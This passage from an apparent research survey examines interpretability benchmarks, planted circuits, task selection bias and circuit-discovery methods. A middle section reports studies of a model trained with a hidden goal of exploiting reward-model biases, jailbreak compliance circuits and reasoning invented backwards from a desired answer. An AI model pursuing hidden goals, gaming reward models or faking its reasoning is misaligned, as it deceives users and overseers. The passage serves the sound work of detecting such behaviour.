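Other mechanisms in language models look much more like programs a person could write in RASP. Induction heads are the best-known example, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes them among the landmark findings in its survey of the field. Another example is GPT-2 small's circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification, which Gupta and colleagues planted in simplified form.

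*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a mechanism that language models use to track which things in a prompt belong together. If the prompt is "Pete likes jam. Ann likes pie. Who likes jam?", the model creates a pointer to Pete, much like a pointer in a computer program, and copies it to the position of "jam". When the question mentions jam, the pointer moves to the last position, and the model follows it to retrieve "Pete".

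Llama-3-8B has a similarly orderly circuit for adding three numbers, in which some components move the numbers to the last position. Khan and colleagues asked AI agents to explain the circuit's ten components, which other researchers had already located. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly, including redundant ones, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partially. Both identified the main step that moves the numbers. The agents may have remembered parts of the explanation, since the circuit had already been published.

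These examples all mainly move information from one position to another, and choosing a position is naturally a discrete operation. The clearest departures from RASP, such as the dials and the overlapping rules, are in how a model represents and transforms the information after moving it. Character counting is an exception because its attention heads also do graded calculations.

If this pattern holds more widely, planted circuits are most likely to resemble natural ones when they copy information between positions. But copying is the rarest role among InterpBench's components, so the suite has few examples of it.

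### How much these accounts explain

None of the percentages above is a share of everything a language model does. The 96% for arithmetic applies to very short problems that the model already solves, and the analysis behind it only identifies the components involved. The 131 successful neurons come from a test on famous names in the most favourable of seven models.

Lindsey and colleagues give the broadest estimate. Their graphs provided satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they think the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

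The successful cases are also a biased sample, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of prompts involve rule-like computation, and that a method succeeds on 60% of these but only 10% of the rest. It will then succeed on 18% + 7% = 25% of all prompts, and 72% of its successes will involve rule-like computation. Someone who read only about the successes would think that rule-like computation was more than twice as common as it is.

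The choice of tasks can have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviour that a model performs consistently well, because its mechanisms are likely to be clearer. This is sensible for making discoveries, but the resulting collection will include too few messy mechanisms. Researchers also tend to choose prompts with a single correct answer, which makes interventions easy to score but leaves out most writing and conversation.

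Tools can miss orderly mechanisms as well. The graphs for Claude take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show why a head attends where it does. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small", for example, the graph left out an important part of the computation, which worked by changing where heads attended. The bias in what researchers have found so far therefore does not always favour computations that resemble short programs.

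### Two senses of "matters most"

A benchmark should contain the computations that matter most, which can mean either the most common ones in frontier models or the most important ones for safety. The two aims lead to different tasks. Predicting line breaks is so common that an earlier analysis ranked it among the 400 main skills of a model with just 70 million parameters, yet mistakes in it are usually harmless. A model that deceived its users in one response in a million could do serious damage, but a random sample of 1,000 responses would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a case.

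Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone are not reliable against this kind of deception, which is one reason to look inside models. Lindsey and colleagues offer partial accounts of several behaviours relevant to safety.

| Behaviour | What they found inside the model |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | General features for "harmful request", which combine features for many specific kinds of harm |
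| Giving in to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals | Separate circuits for complying and refusing, which compete |
| Making up an answer | A default "can't answer" signal, which a familiar name can switch off even when the model lacks the information |
| Giving misleading reasoning | Features for a desired final answer, from which the model works backwards to invent an intermediate result |
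| Pursuing a hidden goal | Features related to the goal, which are active in every conversation with a user |

Researchers deliberately trained the model to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When someone asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

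The features representing the biases contributed only weakly to this answer. General features for cooking had stronger direct connections to "chocolate", as if training had also built in a habit that no longer depended on the goal. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both routes mattered. The researchers could not have predicted this mechanism just from knowing which goal they had trained into the model.

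None of these accounts explains how a model decides to deceive someone or recognises that it is taking a test. The misleading reasoning comes closest to deception, because the model chose steps to fit a conclusion that the text presents as their result. But a false explanation does not by itself show an intention to deceive. Claude's explanation that it carried a one was also false, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to add.

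They also warn against relying on their method for safety checks. It has a significant chance of missing the important computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. These studies give benchmark designers a mechanism to copy for moving a name or a number to another position, but none for deciding to deceive or recognising a test, so a planted version of either would be based on a guess about how natural models do it.

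## How task selection changes a method's score

Benchmarks usually summarise a method by its average score over all their tasks, which depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the method. Task selection bias is the difference between a method's average on a benchmark and its average on the computations one cares about, when the only cause is that the two contain kinds of computation in different proportions.

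Suppose there are K kinds of computation. Let s_k be the method's mean score on kind k, w_k the share of the suite's tasks that belong to this kind, and t_k its share of the target, meaning the computations one wants to know about. Each set of shares adds up to one. Then

suite average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

target average = t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + t_K s_K

bias = (w₁ − t₁)s₁ + (w₂ − t₂)s₂ + … + (w_K − t_K)s_K.

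The differences w_k − t_k add up to zero, so a method that scores the same on every kind of task has no bias, even if the suite over-represents some kinds. Bias can arise only if w_k and t_k differ for some kinds and the method scores differently across kinds.

### A worked example

The scores and target shares in this example are invented. The suite shares roughly match those of InterpBench's 69 later models, 46 of which have elementwise tasks.

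| Kind of computation | Score | Share of suite | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Routing (moving information between positions) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Distributed statistical | 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 |

The suite average is 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.40 = 0.87. The target average is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60, so the bias is 0.27. The method falls 0.13 short of a perfect score on the suite but 0.40 short on the target, about three times as much.

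### Noise, unnatural weights and tuning

Three other problems can make a suite's average misleading. One is sampling noise, the chance variation from testing a limited number of tasks. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 84 independent tasks has a standard error of about 0.02. With 8,400 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.002, but a bias of 0.27 would stay the same if the designers chose the extra tasks in the same way. InterpBench has many near-duplicate tasks, which make the noise larger than this calculation suggests.

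Another is that a method may do better on a planted circuit than on a natural one of the same kind, because of how the weights came about. If p_k is the method's score on planted models and n_k its score on natural models, the gap between the suite average and the true target average is the sum over all kinds of

(w_k − t_k)p_k + t_k(p_k − n_k).

The first term is task selection bias, and the second is the effect of planting. Gupta and colleagues measured a related effect by running ACDC, a circuit discovery method, on both Tracr's models and SIIT models of the same tasks. For all but five tasks, ACDC identified the true connections at least as well in Tracr's models as in the SIIT models. Task selection can't explain the difference, because the tasks were the same.

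Developers can also tune a method to a suite's particular tasks, so that it scores higher on them than on new tasks of the same kind. Mueller and colleagues guard against this in MIB, their benchmark of natural-model tasks, by keeping some test data private. For the name-completion task, the private sentences contain names and objects that the public ones don't. Testing on the private sentences can expose a method fitted to the public ones, but it can't reveal selection bias, because the task is still to complete a sentence with a name.

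### What reweighting can repair

If a suite contains every kind of computation but in the wrong proportions, a researcher can correct the average by weighting each task of kind k by t_k/w_k. Suppose the suite in the example had shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The plain average would be 0.82, but reweighting would give exactly 0.60. The reweighted average would be noisier, because in a suite of 84 tasks, about eight statistical tasks would determine half of the result.

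If a benchmark had no statistical tasks, their weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. Reweighting only the other two kinds gives 0.80, the average for the half of the target that they cover. If the unknown score on the other half can be anything from 0 to 1, the target average can be anything from 0.40 to 0.90. The width of this range equals the target share of the untested kinds, so adding more elementwise or routing tasks doesn't narrow it.

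Reweighting also assumes that each task in the suite represents its kind. A method's score on copying a token across ten positions may not predict its score on copying one across thousands, in which case the two should count as separate kinds. Reweighting requires a target share for each kind as well, and nobody knows these shares for a large language model. A researcher can still report the average score under several assumed mixes to show how much it depends on the mix.

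A second benchmark can reveal bias in the first one's choice of tasks only if its own tasks are different. Khan and colleagues built their test of AI agents from InterpBench's models, so agreement between the two benchmarks doesn't rule out a shared bias.

### When the ranking survives

Researchers often use a benchmark to choose between methods, and a bias that is the same for every method doesn't affect that choice. The next table adds two invented methods to the one from the example, now called A.

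| Method | Elementwise | Routing | Statistical | Suite average | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Method A beats B by 0.05 on every kind of task, so it also beats B by 0.05 in both averages. Method C is worse than A at elementwise tasks but much better at statistical ones, so it comes last on the suite and first on the target. In general, if a_k and b_k are two methods' scores on kind k, their biases differ by the sum over k of (w_k − t_k)(a_k − b_k). This difference is zero if one method's lead is the same on every kind.

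Two facts about real methods therefore matter: how much their scores vary with the kind of task, and whether their order does too.

### Five methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit discovery methods on their 16 main models.

| Method | How it judges connections |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Works backwards from the output, replaces each connection's signal with the one from another input, and removes the connection if the output barely changes |
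| Node subnetwork probing | Uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many |
| Edge subnetwork probing | Does the same for individual connections |
| EAP (edge attribution patching) | Estimates the effect of every replacement at once from the model's gradients |
| EAP-IG | Improves this estimate by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs |

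The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect method gets 1.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 54% |
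| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 56% |

The last column compares ACDC's score on a random task with the other method's score on a separately chosen random task. Some of the p-values look surprisingly small beside these figures. Gupta and colleagues name a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but the p-value for node probing exactly matches a value that a paired test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) can give for 16 tasks. A paired test compares the methods task by task, so it can detect a small but consistent lead. This value implies that ACDC beat node probing on at least 13 of the 16 tasks.

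ACDC's developers had earlier compared it with subnetwork probing on a few tasks, mostly ones whose circuits people had found by hand, and the two methods did about equally well. The new tasks may favour ACDC, but the difference in results could also arise because the new models were much smaller and trained with SIIT, or because the answer keys came from a different source.

Gupta and colleagues suspect that the way they trained the SIIT models lowered the scores of subnetwork probing and EAP. Both methods rely on gradients, which were very small in these models, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. ACDC doesn't rely on gradients, and EAP-IG does, but the small gradients did not seem to hurt it. The scoring may also have put node probing at a disadvantage, because it chooses components and the test was about connections. They counted a connection as found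 whenever node probing kept the components at both ends.

The ranking of the methods also changed within the suite. On one task, which checks whether each token has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat ACDC. The task appears to be elementwise and to have a one-component circuit, but these properties alone don't explain the reversal, because seven of the other main tasks appear to share them and Gupta and colleagues single out only this one. They leave the cause to future work.

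### One task in planted and natural models

MIB allows a comparison with the task held fixed, because Mueller and colleagues tested methods on name completion in one planted model as well as in natural models. For the planted model they report AUROC. For natural models they use the faithfulness score described earlier, which is 1 when a circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer. They plot faithfulness against circuit size and measure the area between this curve and 1:

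CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's connections. CMD stands for circuit-model distance, and 0 is best.

| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
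| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact edge patching measures the effect of replacing each connection instead of estimating it. It did worse than random scores on the planted model but was marginally the best method on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because it is so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and because it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions, tied with EAP-IG-inputs on the planted model but was far behind on both natural models.

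Task selection can't explain these reversals, because the task stays the same while the model's size, its training and the measure change. A method scores well on AUROC if it finds the true connections, and on CMD if it finds connections that reproduce the behaviour. With only one planted model, we can't tell which of these differences matters most.

### Several tasks in one natural model

Llama 3.1 8B is a better test of whether the task matters, since MIB has scores for this model on every task. The table shows CMD, so lower is again better.

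| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

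The scores vary widely across the columns, even though the model, its training and the measure are the same in each. EAP-IG-activations is almost perfect on names and arithmetic but gets only halfway from random to perfect on the hard science questions. The order of the methods also changes with the task. Node attribution patching, which ranks individual neurons, is far better than information flow routes on names but worse on arithmetic. EAP and EAP-IG-activations tie on names, but EAP is clearly ahead on science, a difference that a benchmark with only name and arithmetic tasks would not show.

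The pattern doesn't match the invented example, because arithmetic is one of the two tasks with the best scores even though Llama adds numbers using many neurons and overlapping codes. These methods mostly choose among connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, so they can locate the right layers without separating the individual mechanisms inside them. How hard a computation is for a method depends on how much detail the answer has to contain.

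The tasks also differ in their prompts and amount of data, as well as their kind of computation. The science prompts are longer and more varied, and multiple choice has only 110 training examples and 50 test questions, compared with 10,000 training examples for names. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on MIB's private test data, where EAP's multiple-choice score for Llama was 0.09 instead of 0.18. This put EAP ahead of EAP-IG-activations, which scored 0.13. Small differences in these multiple-choice scores may therefore be noise.

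The model can matter as much as the task. On the easy science questions, EAP-IG-activations scored 0.04 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.30 for Llama. In the shared task reported by Arad and colleagues, one team improved on EAP-IG by filtering out connections whose effects changed direction between samples of the data. Its method scored 0.07 on multiple choice for Gemma and 0.45 for Llama. None of the eight submitted circuit-finding methods has a score on the planted model, so the results don't show whether progress on natural models carries over to planted ones.

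Overall averages mix these effects. In MIB, name completion accounts for 4 of the 11 combinations of model and task, and the science questions appear only with Gemma and Llama, the two largest models. A method that scores badly on science questions may therefore work poorly on stored knowledge, larger models, or both. Slow methods have scores only for the smaller models, so their averages cover an easier or harder set of cases than the averages of fast methods do.

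### When a faithfulness score favours the worse circuit

The results for natural models rely on faithfulness, so it matters whether this measure works equally well on every task. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the worse of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. Their October 2026 results cover four tasks in natural models and ten from InterpBench.

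The main experiment used no discovery method. For each task, it had four steps:

1. Start from the circuit that earlier researchers published or that came with the planted model.
2. Swap some of its connections for others from outside the circuit, keeping its size the same. The number swapped ranged from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level.
3. Score each version's faithfulness F on 100 prompts, by how closely its output probabilities match the full model's.
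4. Measure its performance Q on 100 other prompts, by how often it gives the same answer as the full model.

For one task, in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one, Q instead measures how often the completed year is later. In both measurements, the parts outside the circuit received activations from other prompts. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the one with the lower Q, faithfulness misranks the pair when F(W) > F(B). Ties stay in the total but don't count as misrankings. Most tasks had 180 versions and so 16,110 pairs.

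| Task | Pairs misranked |
|---|---|
| **Natural models** | |
| Complete an acronym | 7.8% |
| Complete a sentence with a name | 6.1% |
| Complete Python documentation | 5.6% |
| Complete a later year | 4.4% |
| **InterpBench models** | |
| Rescale token frequencies to between 0 and 1 | 16.3% |
| Scale a sequence by its maximum | 4.5% |
| Move tokens to other positions (five tasks) | 0.7–3.0% |
| Halve or double half of the sequence (two tasks) | 0.9–1.4% |
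| Task 113 | 1.5% |

Rates range from 4.4% to 7.8% on the natural tasks and from 0.7% to 16.3% on the planted ones, so the planted tasks differ more among themselves than the two groups typically differ from each other. Pooling all pairs gives a rate of 5.7% for natural models and 3.1% for planted ones. Without the token-frequency task, which is one of ten, the planted rate would be 2.0%.

Faithfulness seems most reliable on planted tasks that move tokens and least reliable on those that combine values from the whole sequence. But only two tasks are of the second type, and the one with the highest error rate is unusual in other ways. Its circuit is the smallest of the ten, too small to make a version with 75% of the connections swapped. This left out many badly damaged circuits, which are usually easy to tell apart from good ones. Its model also has the lowest interchange score in InterpBench.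 Each planted task has its own trained model, so training quality can vary along with the task.

Geng and colleagues chose the ten largest InterpBench circuits that had categorical outputs and passed a technical check. The check was necessary because InterpBench lists a circuit's components and the connections between them, while the experiment needed every connection that carries a component's output. For task 113, this increased the number of connections from 30 to 587. Large circuits allow more different versions, but choosing them favored tasks that need attention. At least nine of the ten do, compared with about a third of all InterpBench tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how faithfulness performs on a typical InterpBench task.

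### The same measure on discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues repeated the test with circuits that four discovery methods found. They ran each method 30 times on each of the 14 tasks and compared circuits of the same size from the same method.

| Method | Misranked, natural models | Misranked, InterpBench models |
|---|---|---|
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 16.2% |
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
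| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |

On the planted models, faithfulness was most reliable for EAP-IG's circuits and least reliable for those from edge subnetwork probing. On the natural models, the two methods' positions were reversed. A researcher who used only InterpBench to decide when to trust faithfulness would reach the wrong conclusion about natural models.

EAP-IG's figure is low because, on seven of the ten planted tasks, its circuits agreed with the full model 100% of the time on average, leaving no worse circuit for faithfulness to rank higher. Easy tasks produce such ties, which make a measure look reliable without testing it. Geng and colleagues cite ties, along with differences in tasks and candidate circuits, as reasons not to attribute the gap between the two groups to model size or planting alone.

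Most mistakes were minor. In half of the misranked pairs of discovered circuits, the preferred circuit's Q was lower than the other's by at most 0.67 percentage points on natural models and 0.11 points on planted ones. The mistakes were more serious in the first experiment, where 12% of misrankings on natural models and 24% on planted ones involved a loss of at least 5 points.

The choice of replacement activations affected the results more than the choice of suite. When Geng and colleagues calculated faithfulness with zeros instead of activations from other prompts, the misranking rate for the task on later years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. For a planted task that swaps neighbouring elements, it rose from 1.2% to 70.1%.

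They think that replacing activations outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, which can favour a circuit that happens to be less affected by the replacements. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked and restored some of the original activations. For 96 pairs (49 of 50 from natural models and 47 of 50 from planted ones), they found a restoration that made faithfulness score the better circuit higher, and it also worked on new prompts. The mistakes may therefore have a similar cause in both groups, even though they occur at different rates.

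Q is also a limited standard because, like faithfulness, it can't show whether a circuit uses the model's own mechanism. On the Python documentation task, even the published circuit matched the model's answers only 34% of the time, which means many of the comparisons on that task were between two poor circuits.

### Separating the task from the model

Isolating the effect of the task requires comparing several kinds of computation within the same model. Sheng and Fu (2026) did this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Each model they compared performed four tasks that need one rule and five that combine rules. For example, to prove "p and q", a model has to join two known statements. To prove "(p and q) or r", it has to do this and then choose the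 left side of the "or".

The circuits for combined tasks contained components that the single-rule circuits lacked. Removing these components from one of the models lowered its accuracy on combined tasks but mostly preserved it on single-rule ones. Since both kinds of task were run on the same weights, neither model size nor training can explain the difference.

Sheng and Fu compared circuits from two differently trained models by their ten highest-scoring attention heads. The overlap was high, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. They knew which logical rules each task required, but not which components should carry them out, so they could not measure how accurately a method found the true circuit.

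Planting circuits for several tasks in one model would supply the missing ground truth. Rivadeneira Quintero's circuits for arithmetic and reasoning problems already use the same host model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They would let researchers compare exact procedures with each other, but not with statistical knowledge.

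## What passing or failing on planted circuits shows about larger models

The papers introducing the main suites claim only that a method should cope with planted circuits before anyone trusts it on natural ones, not that its scores will carry over to large language models. If they are right, even a narrow suite is useful for weeding out bad methods. Task selection bias may inflate a method's average score, but this use doesn't require an accurate average.

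Lindner and colleagues call tests on Tracr's models a "minimum bar". They warn that a tool could do well by exploiting the fact that every variable in these models has its own dimensions. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis" and expect methods that can't find accurate circuits there to fail on the best language models too. "Easiest case" would be a better name, since the argument depends on InterpBench's models being simple. Thurnherr and Scheurer reason that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on Tracr's models, though not necessarily the reverse. They recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights are far sparser than those of trained models.

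All three versions rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Planted circuits are easier to interpret than natural ones.
2. A method that fails on an easier circuit will also fail on a harder one.
3. Therefore, a method that fails on planted circuits will fail on natural ones.

The argument gives a reason to reject methods but none to accept them.

Some researchers use planted circuits to develop methods. Tan and colleagues extended InterpBench because it had too few model-task pairs to train a general circuit-finding method, and they held out 16 cases for testing. Success on those cases would show that a method works on new planted circuits, but it would still need to be tested on natural ones.

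### Are planted circuits easier?

The table directly compares the published circuit in GPT-2 small and the planted circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Gupta and colleagues measured a component's effect as the share of outputs that change when they replace its activation with the one from another input.

| Components | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
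|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, in the circuit | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 small, outside it | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Planted model, in the circuit | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Planted model, outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mean effect of a component in GPT-2's circuit is 0.028, which is above the upper quartile, so a few components with large effects raise the mean. About a quarter of the circuit's components have no more effect than a typical component outside the circuit.

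A tester who counts changed answers would need roughly 2,400 prompts per component to distinguish the median component inside GPT-2's circuit (1.4% of answers changed) from the median one outside it (0.8%) by two standard errors. In the planted model, a handful of prompts would be enough. Methods that measure changes in the model's scores, rather than changed answers, can work with fewer prompts.

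The two circuits also differ in other ways. Each step of the planted circuit occupies a whole layer, and swapping a layer naturally has a larger effect than swapping one head. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. Even so, finding the planted circuit only shows that a method can detect effects about 70 times larger than the typical effect in GPT-2.

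This supports the premise that planted circuits are easier, at least for methods that test one component at a time. Yet exact edge patching, which tests connections one at a time, failed on MIB's planted model and succeeded on GPT-2 small. Although the two scores measure different things, they don't suggest that natural models are simply harder than planted ones.

### More than one kind of difficulty

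A circuit can be easy for one method and hard for another, so a method that fails on a circuit that seems easy may still succeed on one that seems hard. Lindner and colleagues concede this when they write that some methods might rely on features present in real models but missing from compiled ones.

Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which activations vary most. It lost variables that `frac_prevs` needs, but it would keep most of the curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It can miss a variable stored in a single low-variance dimension and still find one spread over several high-variance dimensions.

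Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features, because each InterpBench model performs one small task and has too few features for the results to mean much. A failure there would not have been evidence about how a sparse autoencoder performs on a language model, where overlapping features are common.

### The case of edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) did badly on planted circuits and well on natural ones. It came last of the five methods that Gupta and colleagues ran on InterpBench. EAP's score on one random task was higher than the score of its close relative, EAP-IG, on another only 11% of the time.

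They suspect that the very small gradients in these models lowered its score. A small invented example shows why this could matter. Let z be the lead of the right answer's score over the only wrong answer's, and let the loss be

ln(1 + e^−z).

Suppose z is 10, and swapping in a signal from another input changes it to −10. The loss rises from almost 0 to 10. EAP doesn't run the swap. It multiplies the change in z by the slope of the loss at the starting point, which is only −0.000045:

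(−20) × (−0.000045) = 0.0009.

The true change is more than 10,000 times as large. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. With ten evenly spaced points, the average is −0.5 and the estimate is (−20) × (−0.5) = 10, which is correct.

This can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order in which a method ranks connections. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor would leave the score unchanged. Small gradients must therefore shrink some estimates more than others, or let rounding errors disturb the order. Uneven shrinking could occur where a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position. A small change in the attention scores then hardly moves the attention, so connections that determine where the head attends would look unimportant, while those that supply the content it copies would not. This is likely in planted circuits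 with yes-or-no attention.

Gupta and colleagues checked whether their models were realistic, but the check could not have revealed this problem. They ran ACDC on SIIT models, Tracr models and ordinarily trained models of the same tasks, and measured accuracy after removing the components that ACDC excluded. Across five tasks, the results for SIIT models had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models. Unlike EAP, ACDC does not use gradients, so two models can give similar results with ACDC and very different results with EAP.

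EAP does well on natural models, although a researcher who required methods to pass InterpBench would have discarded it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* names it as one of the two best attribution methods in MIB, and EAP's circuits for names and arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

Defenders of the bar can reply that EAP may be finding the wrong circuits in Llama, since a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour without being the one the model uses. Nobody can rule this out. But if they dismiss every success on natural models this way, no result could count against their argument, and only its premises support it.

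EAP's failure on planted models is nonetheless real. Across InterpBench's 16 main tasks, Gupta and colleagues found it significantly worse than each of the other four methods (p < 0.001 for each comparison). It is reasonable to conclude that EAP is unreliable in models like these. If small gradients are the cause, it may also be unreliable on natural models that are extremely confident in their answers. Users can check for this by comparing some of its estimates with real swaps. The result doesn't justify rejecting EAP for natural models in general.

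### How much a failure should count

Exceptions make the planted test less useful as a minimum bar, but not useless. Suppose half of all new methods work on natural models, and half of the methods that don't work still pass the planted test. The table shows how the chance that a method works depends on how often working methods pass. All these numbers are invented.

| Share of good methods that pass | Chance that a method works if it fails | Chance that it works if it passes |
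|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 90% | 17% | 64% |
| 70% | 38% | 58% |

The strict minimum-bar argument assumes the first row. If one good method in ten fails for reasons peculiar to planted models, a failure is still strong evidence against a method, but if three in ten do, the evidence is weak enough that a promising method deserves another test. Nobody has measured this share. Measuring it would require an independent way to tell which methods work on natural models.

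A researcher can learn more from a failure by finding its cause. A method that misses a circuit because it can't follow information through two layers should worry anyone who wants to use it on a language model, which has dozens of layers. A failure that occurs because the benchmark model has no overlapping features is much less worrying.

### From passing to trust

HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an AI agent that Khan and colleagues built in 2026, has been tested on both kinds of circuit. It starts with a circuit whose components have already been located. For each component, the agent observes the activations, proposes a role, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes it, the agent tries again, up to three attempts in total. It then states what task the whole circuit performs.

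Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with several language models on 84 planted circuits. They then tried three of these models on the ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. To make the component scores comparable, each score in the table is an average in which a correct description counts as one point and a partly correct one as half a point.

| Language model | Planted: task identified | Planted: component descriptions | Llama: component descriptions | Llama: fully correct |
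|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 0.90 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1 of 10 |

Gemini scored best on the planted circuits and by far the worst on the natural one in Llama. Claude and GPT-5.4 described components better in Llama than in the planted models, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that planted circuits are easier. Differences in scoring may explain this. Two language models judged the descriptions of planted components, and the lower score counted, whereas three people judged the Llama descriptions by majority vote. Memory of published explanations is a less likely reason, because the Llama circuit's discoverers published it after the models' reported training cut-offs.

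The Llama circuit tests whether an agent can distinguish components that cause the answer from those that only correlate with it, a skill the planted circuits hardly require. Khan and colleagues deliberately included four components whose activity points towards the right answer but whose removal makes almost no difference, and Gemini often mistook such signals for causes. In InterpBench, training suppresses the effects of everything outside the circuit, and HyVE receives only the components inside it, so an agent can usually assume that every component it sees matters.

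Llama's circuit also has backups. One head is mainly responsible for bringing the third number to the final position, and two others can take over.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The first backup only | 98.0% |
| The main head only | 74.7% |
| The main head and the first backup | 41.4% |
| The main head and both backups | 12.1% |

Claude first proposed that the second backup head was one of the main heads carrying the third number. Removing it made no difference, so Claude correctly proposed that it was a backup and tested it with the other two heads switched off. An agent that never tested its first idea would have mistaken the backup for a main head.

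On planted circuits, by contrast, an agent can often identify the task without such tests. HyVE receives example inputs and outputs, and many tasks are simple enough to guess from these. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini still identified 69% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4's score fell only from 63% to 60%. They also gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same language model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases and did not load the network at all in four.

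An 83% score for identifying tasks is therefore evidence that an agent can work out what a small network does, but only weak evidence that it can work out how the network does it. The eight correct descriptions in Llama are better evidence that it can work out how, but they all come from one circuit that other researchers had already located. That circuit does arithmetic, and half of its components move numbers between positions, the kind of operation where planted and natural circuits are most alike. The eight descriptions are therefore little reason to trust the agent on a circuit that recalls facts or determines whether the model refuses a request.

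### Would better planted models settle the matter?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Furman argued that interpretability lacks the kind of benchmark that quickly exposes bad ideas in other areas of machine learning. Furman's example was a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a simple and fully understood microprocessor. The analyses produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works.

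The study is also a minimum-bar argument, and a neuroscientist can object to it on the same grounds. Methods that average over many noisy, redundant neurons may work on a brain but fail on a chip, where a single broken transistor can stop a program.

One of InterpBench's creators replied to Furman that researchers could require methods to succeed on models with known algorithms. They would then only need to make these models realistic enough, rather than deal with every possible source of error. InterpBench was an attempt at this, and this creator still thought a better version could work.

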